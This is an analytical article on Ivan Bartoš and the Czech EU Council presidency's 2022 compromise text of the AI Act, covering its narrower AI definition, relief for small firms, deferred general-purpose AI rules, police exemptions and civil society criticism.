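# Ivan Bartoš on AI regulation: innovation, fundamental rights and the Czech compromise on the EU AI Act

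## What Bartoš said about AI regulation in 2022, and the office he held

Ivan Bartoš (born 1980) is a Czech politician who served as Deputy Prime Minister for Digitalisation from December 2021 to September 2024. His role in AI regulation falls mostly between July and December 2022, when Czechia held the presidency of the Council of the EU. In the Council, ministers of the member states amend and adopt EU laws together with the European Parliament. On 6 December Bartoš chaired the meeting where the ministers agreed on their version of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. He described this version as a "delicate balance" between promoting innovation and respecting fundamental rights.

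He came to politics from the technology industry. His official biography, the Czech government's *Ivan Bartoš*, lists a doctorate in information science and more than a decade of work with databases and business software, including posts at the recruitment site Monster and at T-Mobile. In 2009 he helped found the Czech Pirate Party. Pirate parties grew out of opposition to copyright law and campaign for internet freedom and privacy. Shortly before the presidency began, a Politico profile described his attack on a Commission proposal against online child abuse, which he said would create a "completely inadmissible obligation" to search private e-mails and chats. The Pirates were a small party in the coalition when he took office on 17 December 2021, and Markéta Gregorová, a fellow Pirate, told Politico that the party was in "a very weak position" within the government.

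In his recorded remarks of 2022, Bartoš hardly talked about AI in terms of privacy and surveillance, although given his background, one would expect them to be his main themes.

### The AI Act and the chair's part in it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few, including social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour, and techniques that influence people subliminally. High-risk systems, which can seriously affect safety or fundamental rights, must meet strict requirements on matters such as data quality and technical documentation. Annex III lists many of these uses, including recruitment and law enforcement. Some other systems have disclosure requirements. For example, a person who writes to a chatbot must be told that it is a machine. Most everyday AI, such as translation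 programs, faces few or no new duties.

The Council and the Parliament must both adopt a proposal of this kind. In the Council, national officials go through the text in a working party, and the presidency redrafts it in successive "compromise texts" to win the governments' agreement. Ministers then adopt a "general approach", the Council's position for the talks ahead. The Parliament settles its own position separately. Negotiators from both institutions and the Commission then meet in "trilogues" to work out a single text. Bartoš was therefore announcing the Council's opening position in December 2022, and the Parliament had yet to finish its own.

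The presidency passes from one member state to another every six months. Bill Echikson and Charles Martinet, who profiled Bartoš in the summer of 2022 for the think tank CEPA, explained that the Czechs' task was to forge compromises. They could influence policy by setting the agenda and leading the negotiations, but could not impose their own positions. For example, when the working party met to discuss the first Czech redraft of the AI Act, only the Netherlands objected loudly, because it found the new definition of AI too vague, while France wanted a shorter list of high-risk uses, according to Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk* (2022), which drew on Euractiv's reporting. Governments had until 2 September to send written comments, and the presidency would then write the next version.

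The chair has real power because it writes the draft that the other 26 governments react to, but to get a deal it has to include what they need. The Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022), for instance, backs the final Czech text but also asks for improvements that the German government had set out in writing on 8 November. The text of December 2022 is therefore weak evidence of what Bartoš himself wanted, and when he praised it, he was partly speaking as a chairman whose compromise had held together.

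Others had paired innovation with rights before Bartoš. The Council's press release of 6 December 2022, which the Commission's Futurium site republished as *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), described the 2021 proposal as part of a policy to foster the development and uptake of "safe and lawful AI that respects fundamental rights". It credited the proposal with promoting investment and innovation and improving enforcement of existing law on rights and safety. Pingen (2023), in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, gave much the same account: the Commission wanted to make Europe a global hub for trustworthy AI and to balance the technology's risks and benefits. Agence Europe's *AI, data and digital wallet, EU states take stock of progress* (2022) reported that France, which held the presidency before Czechia, insisted at the ministers' meeting of 3 June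 2022 on the support that innovation needed and on the use of AI in industry. After the Czech presidency, the European Commission (2025) still gave the finished Act's objective as promoting innovation and the uptake of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

### From January to November 2022

Bartoš's first recorded mentions of AI in 2022 give little detail. On 24 January he told Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, that AI was one of the key themes for Czechia, according to *Česko v digitální Evropě* (2022), a Czech government newsletter on European digital policy. On 21 April he closed a Politico conference on AI with an interview that touched on sensitive points of the AI Act. The government's newsletter of 2 May lists the interview topics but quotes none of his answers.

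Bartoš gave the fullest account of his thinking in his own words to Euractiv's *The Tech Brief*, a podcast on EU technology policy. It interviewed him in Luxembourg during the ministers' meeting in early June, a month before he took the chair. Biometric Update's *Will Czech Republic reach its AI, digital identity goals* (2022) printed the longest extracts. Bartoš compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two laws on online platforms that the EU had just negotiated. With those, he said, "we were kind of looking backward to what already happened" on the internet. With AI, he said, the EU stood "at five to twelve", a Czech idiom for the last moment to act. He wanted legal frameworks that would say "this is ok" and bring people "to the future".

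Bartoš argued that the platform laws had arrived after a few global companies had already shaped the market, but that a law on AI could come early enough to steer the technology's development. That summer, Czech Radio ran an interview with him under a headline to the effect that Europe had missed the train on regulating data, as the web address in the Czech government's July newsletter shows. CEPA's profile also used the podcast passage, but in a smoother version that left out the phrase "five minutes to twelve". Without that urgency, the passage read as a plain welcome to the technology.

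In the same interview he made the remark that reporters repeated most often: "We don't even have a definition of artificial intelligence." Taken literally, this was wrong, because the Commission's proposal contained a definition, which the Council later narrowed. He presumably meant that the governments had not agreed on one. Biometric Update paraphrases him as distinguishing AI from algorithms in general, such as those that affect how people access government services. This suggests he worried that the law might cover ordinary software, but the published extracts contain nothing more on this point.

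Reporters also disagreed about which laws his timetable covered. Bartoš said he wanted a general approach "during our presidency on both". Biometric Update took "both" to mean the AI Act and the law on digital identity, while the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, took it to mean the AI Act and the Data Act, a law on sharing industrial data.

On 21 June the Czech government held a press conference on its digital priorities. The slides, *Priority CZ PRES v oblasti digitální agendy* (2022), presented the AI Act solely as a means of protection. According to them, the law should stop machines from discriminating against citizens and would, for example, ban biometric identification in public, including facial recognition. The slides are press-office text and do not attribute the wording to the minister. They also overstated the proposal, since the Commission's ban on live biometric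 identification by police had exceptions.

On 8 July Bartoš set out the presidency's priorities and insisted that the texts on AI and digital identity "can have a direct effect on European citizens", according to Mangin's *Czech Presidency of EU Council makes cybersecurity one of priorities* (2022). On 13 July he spoke to the European Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy, whose members would help shape Parliament's position. Mangin's *AI, digital ID wallet and cybersecurity of institutions* (2022) reports that he promised a common position on AI by the end of the term. A summary in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Czech Presidency outlines priorities to EP committees* (2022) says he aimed "to secure a Council position on the AI Act". Both accounts give his aim but no argument for it. He spoke more warmly that day about the digital identity wallet, which he described as a big step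 forward for citizens.

Bartoš's most pro-business statement is also the most thinly sourced. CEPA's profile reported that for Czechia, "an export-oriented country", the AI Act must in his view remain "business and innovation-friendly". Only the second phrase is quoted from him; the reference to exports may be his reasoning or the profile's explanation. The profile gives no date or occasion for the quotation, but connects it with his proposal, reported by Politico, to take several uses, such as software that sets insurance prices, out of the stricter rules. The quotation fits what the presidency was doing at the time, so there is little reason to doubt it, but it is weak evidence of his philosophy.

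Prague hosted two relevant conferences on 3 and 4 November. One was the presidency's EU Secure and Innovative Digital Future, which the *prg.ai newsletter #27* (2022), from a Prague AI association, announced as a conference on cybersecurity. The other was SOLAIR, an academic conference on law, AI and robotics, where Bartoš gave one of the opening speeches, alongside the Commission's vice-president Věra Jourová. *Report from the SOLAIR Conference 2022* (Solarczyk Krausová, 2023) names the speakers but does not describe what Bartoš said.

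### The "delicate balance" of December

On 6 December the ministers adopted the general approach, and the Council published a quotation from Bartoš in its press release and on its page for the meeting, the Council of the EU's *Rada pro dopravu, telekomunikace a energetiku (telekomunikace), 6. prosince 2022* (2022). Bartoš said that AI was "of paramount importance for our future" and that the ministers had achieved "a delicate balance which will boost innovation and uptake" of the technology across Europe. The balance he described was between the benefits of AI and "full respect" for citizens' fundamental rights. Several people often help write a minister's quotation for a press release, but this one appears under his name on the Council's site and is the authoritative version of the claim.

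Euractiv's report of the same day, *EU countries adopt a common position on Artificial Intelligence rulebook* (2022), attributes a different statement to him, that the final Czech text takes account of the member states' key concerns and "preserves the delicate balance" between protecting fundamental rights and promoting the uptake of AI. This statement does not appear in the Council's press release, on its meeting page, or in the presidency's own press release, *EU ministers for digitalisation meet in Brussels* (2022), where Bartoš praises the Czech diplomats for winning unanimous agreement. EUROGIP's *Council of the EU calls for safe AI* (2022) attributes the same thought to him in slightly different words, which looks more like a retranslation than independent confirmation. Bartoš may well have said it while introducing the text to the ministers, but the attribution rests on Euractiv's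 report.

To "preserve" a balance, rather than "achieve" one, implies that it already existed, in the Commission's proposal or in the earlier drafts, and that the Czech changes did not upset it. This is a more modest claim than saying that the negotiation produced the balance, and it fits the history of the formula better.

A week later, on 13 December, Bartoš spoke in Prague at a forum on the ethics of AI held under the patronage of UNESCO. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Czernin Palace hosted the Global Forum* (2022) quotes him welcoming a "human-centric approach to digital technologies" and praising UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics for its ambition "to protect human rights and human dignity". He does not mention innovation in the quoted remarks. The recommendation is not binding, so praising it committed him to less than similar praise for the AI Act would have.

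### What he meant by innovation and by rights

Bartoš spoke of innovation in broad terms. In June he described progress that would help people, and in December he mentioned "uptake" alongside innovation, a term that covers the hospital or factory that buys an AI system as well as the company that builds one. None of his quoted remarks on AI from 2022 mentions startups. The Council's press release announced more proportionate caps on fines for startups and small firms, but in that passage the Council's press office was describing the text.

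He was vaguer still about rights. He spoke of "fundamental rights" in one place and "human rights and human dignity" in another, but did not connect any particular right to the AI Act. His government's publications were more specific. The June slides mention discrimination; the presidency's December press release names the right to privacy, along with trustworthiness and transparency, which it calls European values; and the Czech government's newsletter of 20 December adds the protection of health. Bartoš, a Pirate Party member who had just denounced the scanning of private messages, surely cared about privacy, but he did not use the word in his surviving quotations on the AI Act.

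It is harder to tell whether Bartoš saw innovation and fundamental rights as rival aims, because his remarks support both readings. In the podcast, the two seem to support each other, since a law that says early on what is permitted gives developers certainty and guides the technology towards uses that help people. The December statement presents them as a trade-off, using "on the one hand" and "on the other". But it also promises "full" respect for rights, which, read strictly, means that innovation may go only as far as rights allow. That is close to the Commission's idea of trustworthy AI, which holds that people take up a technology because they trust the law to protect them, but Bartoš did not make that argument in any of the quoted remarks.

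His position offers a simpler explanation for the vagueness. All twenty-seven governments could endorse fundamental rights in general, but if their chairman had begun to list which rights the text protected, and against whom, he would have reopened disputes he had spent six months settling. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections* (2022) reproduces an October letter in which civil society groups complained to him by name that the Council's draft lacked essential protections.

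## The innovation side of the Czech compromise

The text that Bartoš praised as a "delicate balance" required less of AI developers than the Commission's proposal did. It covered less software, spared some systems in high-risk fields from the strict requirements, cut the fines for small firms and postponed most of the rules on general-purpose AI (AI that can serve many purposes). The Czech presidency inherited some of these changes and wrote others, mostly in response to complaints that other governments had already made.

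### From the French draft to the ambassadors' agreement

Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of 2021, redrafted the opening articles and the first three annexes, including the definition of AI and the list of high-risk uses. France redrafted the rest and presented the first complete compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), on 17 June 2022.

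The French text already contained much of what the Council later presented as support for innovation. France had simplified the article on regulatory sandboxes, in which firms develop and test AI under an authority's supervision, and had written rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions outside the sandboxes. It had also softened the requirement for error-free training data, so that developers only had to come as close to that standard as they could. But it had also imposed direct duties on the makers of general-purpose AI.

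The Czechs' first contribution, the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), has the same date. It gave the governments numbered options on four questions: how to define AI, how to decide which systems are high-risk, who should enforce the law, and how to word the exclusion for national security. Luca Bertuzzi, who obtained the paper for Euractiv, read it as a sign of continuity with the French presidency.

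National officials debated the paper on 5 July. For each question, the presidency then wrote the option with the widest support into the second compromise text, as it explained in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* of 23 September 2022. The Czechs had some influence because they chose the questions and worded the options, but the other governments decided which options went into the text.

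The working party discussed the second text on 20 July, the third in two parts on 22 and 29 September, and the fourth on 25 October and 8 November. On 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed to send the final version to the ministers without changes. This history comes from the accompanying note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022).

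### A narrower definition of AI

The definition of an AI system determines which products the law covers. The French draft defined AI systems as those that work out how to reach human-set objectives through "learning, reasoning or modelling". It also kept the Commission's Annex I, a list of programming techniques that the Commission could update itself. According to the options paper, many governments found this too broad and ambiguous, and feared that it would cover simple software.

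The paper offered four choices: return to the Commission's definition, keep the French one, or limit the law either to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches or to machine learning alone. The presidency adopted the third. In the final text, an AI system operates with "elements of autonomy", infers how to achieve its objectives using "machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge based approaches", and produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

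In machine learning, a program sets its own parameters from data instead of following step-by-step instructions. A logic- and knowledge-based system combines a store of facts and rules, usually written by human experts, with an "inference engine" that draws conclusions from them. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, exclude any system that automatically executes rules written solely by people. A payroll program that applies fixed tax rates would therefore fall outside the law.

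The cut was smaller than it looks. The Czech text dropped the third heading of the Commission's Annex I, which covered statistical methods, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation, but its recitals treat many of the same methods as forms of machine learning. The July draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), already named Bayesian estimation. The September draft added logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that banks have long used to score borrowers, so a lender using it would still have been running an AI system.

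After the working party discussed the first Czech redraft, Biometric Update reported a Dutch complaint that the new definition was too vague. The complaint had some merit, because the law covers expert systems but not programs that execute human-written rules, even though people write the rules in both. The difference is whether the program reasons over the rules or merely carries them out, and engineers could argue either way about many commercial products.

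The presidency responded by using the recitals to explain the two families of techniques and by letting the Commission specify their technical details later through implementing acts, which it adopts under the member states' supervision. The Commission could no longer extend the definition by updating Annex I. In October the presidency also replaced "a certain level" of autonomy with "elements" of autonomy. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* of 19 October 2022 gives "clarity and precision" as the reason, but the new wording does not seem clearer.

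### Systems that are "purely accessory" to a decision

Under the 2021 proposal, every AI system listed in Annex III was high-risk. Some governments complained that the broad wording would capture systems unlikely to do serious harm. The options paper suggested sharpening or deleting entries, or adding a second test for listed systems. In one version of the test, providers, the firms that develop or market a system, would assess their own products against general criteria. In another, systems that made fully automated decisions would always be high-risk, while those that only informed a human would be high-risk if their information could lead to significant harm. The presidency thought this second version would probably be easier for providers.

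The July draft included the second idea in a new form. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* reported that the presidency had drawn on work by the Commission's expert group on AI and on the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems. At that stage the presidency wanted to consider both how much an output mattered to the decision and how immediate its effect was. The final Article 6(3) keeps only the first consideration. A system on the list is high-risk unless its output is "purely accessory" to the action or decision and is therefore unlikely to create a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

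Two recruitment tools show what the change would have done. The first uses a language model to put every application into the same layout, so that recruiters find education and work experience in the same place. It does not score candidates. The second ranks candidates based on their applications.

Both tools would have been high-risk under the 2021 proposal. Annex III covered AI systems "intended to be used for recruitment or selection" and named screening applications and evaluating candidates only as examples. The maker of the formatting tool would have needed the same risk management, data checks, technical documentation and human oversight as the maker of the ranking tool.

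The 2022 text treats the two tools differently. Both fall under Annex III, which still covers recruitment. But the recitals give document management as an example of an output that may be purely accessory, and the formatting tool fits that description fairly well. Its maker could probably have avoided the high-risk requirements, as long as the tool did not drop or distort qualifications. If the maker had used a simple script with fixed rules instead of a language model, the tool would not have counted as AI.

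The ranking tool stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because its evaluation of the candidates directly shapes who gets an interview. It would normally also count as profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, and under the recitals, profiling should not typically be considered accessory.

Many products lie between these two. A tool might highlight the passages in each application that match the job advertisement and so steer the recruiter's attention without ranking anyone. The phrase "purely accessory" does not make clear how to classify such a tool. Bertuzzi had noted in his report on the options paper that the Commission would need to clarify what counted as a significant contribution to a decision.

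The presidency again responded with an implementing act, this time a compulsory one. The Commission had to specify when an output is purely accessory within a year of the law's entry into force, and the October draft reworded this task to make its purpose clearer. Because most of the law would apply only after three years, firms would have had about two years to adapt. This is a workable answer to the complaint about vagueness, although it left the hardest drafting to the Commission.

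The Czechs also made the list of high-risk uses easier to shorten. Earlier drafts allowed the Commission to add uses but not remove them. The final text let it remove a use that no longer posed significant risks, if the removal did not lower the overall level of protection.

### Small firms, testing and research

A high-risk system needs technical documentation that shows how it meets the requirements. The final text let small and medium-sized firms, including startups, submit "any equivalent documentation" that served the same purpose, unless the authority found it inappropriate. Microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, did not need the formal quality management system that the law required of other providers. They still had to manage risks, monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. In September the presidency denied the exemption to firms with partner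 or linked enterprises, so that a large company could not use a microenterprise to avoid the requirement.

The caps on fines fell much further:

| Infringement | Cap for larger companies (whichever is higher) | Cap for small and medium-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practices | €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover |
| Breach of most other duties | €20 million or 4% | 2% of turnover |
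| Misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | 1% of turnover |

A startup with a turnover of €2 million that neglected its duties for a high-risk system could have been fined at most €40,000. Without the special cap, the maximum would have been €20 million, ten times its annual turnover. But the special cap had no minimum amount, so read literally, it would have protected a startup with no revenue from any fine, even for a prohibited practice.

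The Czechs share credit for the redrafted fines with the French. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable* reported that officials discussed a French redraft of the relevant articles on 5 May 2022, and the French revised the amounts again in June. In October the Czechs added four criteria for setting a fine in an individual case, based on the EU's data protection law. Two of them are whether the firm acted intentionally and what it did to limit the damage.

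The sandboxes offered firms a different kind of relief. A firm would agree a plan with the national authority and develop its system under the authority's guidance before selling it. If the firm kept to the plan and followed the guidance in good faith, the authority could not fine it for breaking the AI Act or other laws covering the supervised system. The firm remained liable for any damage. Smaller firms had priority access.

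The October draft obliged the authority to write an exit report on each project, which inspectors could take into account when they later checked whether the product complied. That would have given a startup a record of its work in the sandbox to show inspectors. But national authorities could choose whether to set up sandboxes, so a firm's chance of using one depended on where it was based.

Outside the sandboxes, a firm could test a high-risk system from Annex III in real conditions for as long as necessary, up to twelve months. It had to send the market surveillance authority a testing plan, and could begin if the authority did not object within 30 days. Participants normally had to give informed consent and could withdraw at any time, and it had to be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The maker of the ranking tool could have tried it on real applicants who agreed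 to take part, before completing the checks required for sale.

The Council called these tests "unsupervised", which is a little misleading because they required a plan, consent and the reporting of serious incidents. The tests may have been more useful to small developers than the sandboxes, since they did not depend on a national authority deciding to run a programme.

The research exemption covered AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also covered research and development activity on AI in general. A university could therefore build a system that ranks job applicants in order to study its biases, but the law would apply in full once someone sold the system to employers. An ordinary commercial AI product would remain subject to the law even when scientists used it in their work.

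### General-purpose AI: rules for later

The AI Act mostly sorts systems by their intended purpose, but a language model has no single intended purpose. Slovenia had dealt with general-purpose AI in a separate article. In May 2022 France replaced that article with a new set of articles that applied the law to such systems if they could be used in high-risk ways, according to *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), a page by the digital policy think tank Open Future. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* of May 2022, France also exempted micro, small and medium-sized firms from the resulting duties.

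The French text of June applied some of the high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose systems. These covered risk management, data quality, technical documentation, accuracy, cybersecurity and parts of the rules on transparency. In September the Czech presidency dropped direct application. Instead, the Commission would have to adopt an implementing act adapting the requirements to these systems within 18 months of the law's entry into force, after carrying out a detailed impact assessment and consulting on it. The presidency stressed that this would leave the final say with the member states.

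The final wording refers to the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, including the record-keeping and human oversight that France had left out, so the Czech version could have ended up stricter than the French one. But the providers of these systems would have faced none of those requirements until the Commission acted, and the Commission could have adapted them heavily.

The deferral left one duty in place, which required providers of general-purpose AI to cooperate with firms that built high-risk products on their systems and to give them the information they needed to comply. This mattered for smaller developers. If the ranking tool ran on another company's language model, the tool's maker would have carried the full high-risk duties while depending on the model's developer for facts about the model's training and limits. The deferral helped the model's developer more than the startup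 using the model.

A provider could also avoid the rules by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith and did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. The Czech text was slightly stricter than the French draft on responding to misuse. It required proportionate measures whenever the provider detected misuse or learned of it, whereas the French draft required action only when "statistically significant trends" of misuse appeared.

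Open Future noted that these provisions stayed the same from late September until the ministers adopted them. The substance did not change, but the presidency made small additions in October, such as confirming that general-purpose AI providers could join sandboxes.

The governments had a reasonable case for waiting. They were trying to regulate a technology that they defined through examples such as speech recognition, translation and question answering, and an impact assessment could have shown which requirements made sense. But the technology was moving faster than the timetable. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the ambassadors had agreed the text and six days before the ministers adopted it. The EU replaced the Czech solution in the final law.

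### The dispute over insurance

Insurance is the clearest case where the Czech presidency tried to make the law less strict and had to compromise. The Commission's original Annex III covered credit scoring but not insurance. By June 2022 the Council's draft listed AI used to set premiums, underwrite (decide whom to insure and on what terms) and assess claims in every kind of insurance. The Slovenian presidency probably added this entry when it redrafted the annex.

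Bartoš wanted to remove the insurance entry and to exempt systems that check the authenticity of travel documents and systems that help cut pollution, according to the Politico report that CEPA cited in the summer. The Czechs did remove the insurance entry for a time, since their list of changes of 19 October states that the new draft would "reinsert some specific use cases" from insurance. They must therefore have deleted it in the July or September draft, and the Politico report points to July.

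The argument continued almost until the ambassadors' vote. PYMNTS, a news site on payments and finance, called insurance a "heated topic" in the Council and described a last-minute change by the presidency under which only AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance would be high-risk. Existing financial law would cover the rest. Micro and small firms would be exempt if they used their own systems to sell their own insurance products. The ministers adopted this version. According to its recitals, badly designed systems could lead to discrimination and financial exclusion, with serious consequences for people's life and health.

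The outcome was a partial defeat for the position attributed to Bartoš. Car and home insurance and the handling of claims stayed off the list, so insurers fared better than under the June draft. But the law would now cover pricing, which he reportedly wanted to exempt, in the two branches where it affects people most. On this point the Council's text was stricter than the Commission's proposal. He did better on the other two uses, the checking of travel documents and pollution control, neither of which appears in the final Annex III.

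## The fundamental rights side of the Czech compromise and its critics

Bartoš promised "full respect" for fundamental rights alongside the benefits of AI. The compromise he was describing widened two of the Commission's bans and gave people a way to complain about unlawful AI. It also excluded national security from the law's scope and exempted police and border authorities from several safeguards that applied to other public bodies. Civil society groups had objected to most of these exemptions in October 2022, while the presidency was still redrafting, but the ministers adopted very little of what the groups asked for.

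### Wider bans on scoring and manipulation

The European Commission had proposed to ban social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. The Council extended the ban to private actors because, according to the recitals, their scores can also discriminate against people and exclude them. For example, landlords who rated tenants by their behaviour on social media and refused flats to those with low scores would probably have broken the law. Evaluations for a specific lawful purpose stayed legal, so a bank could still score borrowers. The Czechs inherited this change, which already appears in a Council of the European Union note on the Slovenian presidency's draft of late 2021.

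The other widened ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour. The Commission had protected people vulnerable because of their age or disability. The Council added those vulnerable because of their social or economic situation, such as people in extreme poverty. It also extended the ban to systems that distorted behaviour without anyone intending it.

The ban still required actual or reasonably likely physical or psychological harm. An app that used AI to push expensive loans on people in debt would not be banned if the harm was purely financial. The recitals leave such cases to existing EU law on unfair commercial practices.

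### Registration, notices and complaints

The Commission had proposed a public EU database where providers would register their high-risk systems. The Council also required public bodies to register before using a system listed in Annex III, and banned them from using any system missing from the database. A journalist could then have found out which welfare offices used AI to decide on benefits.

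The same article exempted police, border, immigration and asylum authorities from registering, as well as authorities that used AI in critical infrastructure. It also exempted the makers of high-risk systems for policing, migration and border control, whom the Commission had wanted to include. Neither the developer nor the police would have had to register a tool that estimates a suspect's risk of reoffending, for example. In these fields, the Council's text required less transparency than the original proposal.

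The rules on emotion recognition followed a similar pattern. The Commission's proposal already required users of such systems to inform the people exposed to them, though the Council of the EU's press release called this a "newly added provision". The Council moved the duty to a separate paragraph and added an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing and investigating crime, so police might not have had to tell people when they used emotion recognition on them. The Commission had made that exception only for biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their physical or behavioural traits.

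The right to complain was a gain, since the Commission's proposal had no complaint procedure. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement could complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the law. The authority had to take the complaint into account, but the provision did not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation. For police systems, each government could choose either the data protection authority or the body that already supervised the police for this role.

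### The national security exclusion

The Commission had excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council excluded all military, defence and national security uses, whether by a public agency or a private company. Biometric Update reported in July that the presidency had clarified this exemption at the request of some member states.

The recitals justify the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that national security work has its own operational needs. For military uses, they add that international law is the more appropriate framework. These are serious legal arguments, but they don't fully explain why the wording is so broad. The article excludes activities outside the scope of EU law "and in any event" those concerning national security. Without the second part, a court could have asked whether a particular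 security measure fell outside EU law.

If police took over a system built for an intelligence service, the AI Act would apply to it. But an intelligence service using a system sold to the police would not have to follow the Act, even its bans. It could run live facial recognition in a city square without authorisation under the Act, although national law and human rights law would still apply.

### Live facial recognition by police

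Live facial recognition, the best-known form of real-time remote biometric identification, compares the faces of everyone who passes a camera with a database of people the police are looking for. The Council warned in its recitals that it can "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from exercising their freedom of assembly. The Commission and the Council both banned the police from using it in public places, with exceptions.

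The Council kept the exception for finding victims of crime and widened the other two. The Commission had allowed police to use the technology against a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life or physical safety, or against a terrorist attack. The Council dropped the word "imminent" and added threats to health and to critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid.

The last exception concerns suspects. The Commission had limited it to the 32 kinds of offence on the European arrest warrant list, provided they carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Council added other "specific offences" with a maximum sentence of at least five years, as well as searches for people who had yet to serve a sentence. Since national law determines these offences and sentences, each government would have had considerable influence over the exception's scope. The recitals still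 mention only the arrest warrant list with its three-year threshold and describe the permitted situations as "narrowly defined".

In its accompanying note, the Council of the EU says the text "clarifies" the purposes for which police may use these systems, which understates the change. But the safeguards were substantial. A court or an independent authority had to approve each use. In urgent cases the police could start without approval but had to request it while the system was running, whereas the Commission would have let them ask afterwards. A member state also had to pass its own law before its police could use the technology, so Czechia could have kept the complete ban that its government's slides had described in June.

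The ban left out several other uses. Searches of recorded footage were high-risk but legal, and border control areas did not count as public places. Private companies had to follow only data protection law and the high-risk rules. The ban also covered only "remote" identification. An earlier draft had dropped the word "remote", and the presidency restored it in October, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council clarifies certain concepts*. The definition in the final text separates scanning a crowd from checks such as unlocking a phone with one's face.

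### Lighter rules for police and border authorities

The Council deleted three uses from the Commission's list of high-risk systems: police detection of deepfakes, crime analytics (software that searches large data sets for hidden patterns or connections between people), and checks on whether travel documents are genuine. The accompanying note gives no reason for the deletions. A plausible reason for the first and third is that they involve examining videos and passports rather than people.

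The deletions mattered less for police than they first appear to. Systems that assess the reliability of evidence remained high-risk, so a deepfake detector used on a video in a criminal case might still have been covered. Crime analytics that profiled individuals also stayed on the list. No remaining entry obviously covered travel document checks, so the maker of a border system would not have had to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy or data quality, even though the system could wrongly reject a genuine passport.

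Bartoš reportedly wanted to exempt the document checks, among other uses. Biometric Update reported that his presidency's July draft had also removed deepfake detection and biometric categorisation from the high-risk list. It cited Euractiv's view that the presidency could offer concessions on uses such as biometric categorisation in negotiations with the Parliament. If that was the plan, the presidency expected the final law to be stricter than the Council's text.

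The Council also relaxed the rules for systems that stayed on the list:

- Under the Commission's proposal, two people had to confirm a biometric match before anyone acted on it. The Council let police, border, migration and asylum authorities skip the second check where EU or national law considered it disproportionate.
- In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities could start using a high-risk system that had not passed the usual checks and request permission during or after its use. If the market surveillance authority refused, they had to stop and discard the results.
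- When police reported a dangerous fault to a system's maker, they did not have to share "sensitive operational data", a term that the text's list of definitions does not include.

The note justifies these changes by the "specificities" of police work, the need for flexibility and the confidentiality of operations. Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish everything the police use, but a weaker one for leaving their systems out of the database altogether, because a section open only to regulators would have solved the problem. The recitals themselves say that police use of AI involves a "significant degree of power imbalance" and can lead to surveillance or arrest.

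### The open letter of October 2022

The most detailed criticism came in an open letter to Bartoš and the other digital ministers. The copy in Fair Trials' *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022) is dated 17 October, two days before the presidency's fourth draft and a month before the ambassadors' vote. AlgorithmWatch's copy lists eleven signatories, including Access Now, Amnesty Tech and European Digital Rights. European Disability Forum, which also signed, gives twelve in *Artificial Intelligence Act needs to protect human rights*, and the announcement by Fair Trials, another signatory, implies ten.

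The letter welcomed the complaint procedure as a positive step and then set out what was missing. Its main demands compare with the final text as follows:

| Demand | Text adopted in December 2022 |
|---|---|
| Users must assess the impact of high-risk systems on fundamental rights and publish the result | Not included |
| People can request clear information about decisions made with AI | Not included |
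| People have a right not to be subject to AI that breaks the rules | Not included |
| Public interest organisations can complain | Largely met, but only for infringements of the Act |
| People have an effective remedy against authorities and users | Not included, though remedies under other laws remain |
| All users register high-risk systems, and public bodies register all their AI | Only public bodies and only high-risk systems, with exemptions for police, migration and others |
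| Civil society takes part on equal terms in standards and enforcement | Partly met, through a permanent stakeholder group and a role in standards |
| Accessibility for people with disabilities is compulsory | Voluntary codes of conduct; the recitals call for accessible notices |
| Full ban on remote biometric identification, live or recorded, by anyone | Ban on live police use only, with exceptions |
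| Ban on AI that predicts crime by profiling people | High-risk, but legal |
| Ban on individual risk profiling and AI lie detectors in migration | High-risk, but legal |
| Ban on predictive analytics used to prevent migration | Not included |
| Ban on emotion recognition | High-risk for police and migration authorities; otherwise mainly a duty to inform people |
| Ban on biometric categorisation in public or by protected characteristics | Duty to inform people, with an exception for police |
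| Return to the Commission's definition of AI | Narrower definition kept |
| Removal of the "purely accessory" test | Kept |
| No transparency exemptions for police and migration authorities | Kept |
| Narrower exclusion for national security | Broad exclusion kept |

Some of these refusals count less than others against Bartoš's claim. A complete ban on biometric identification, for instance, went well beyond the Commission's proposal, and 27 governments were unlikely to agree on it.

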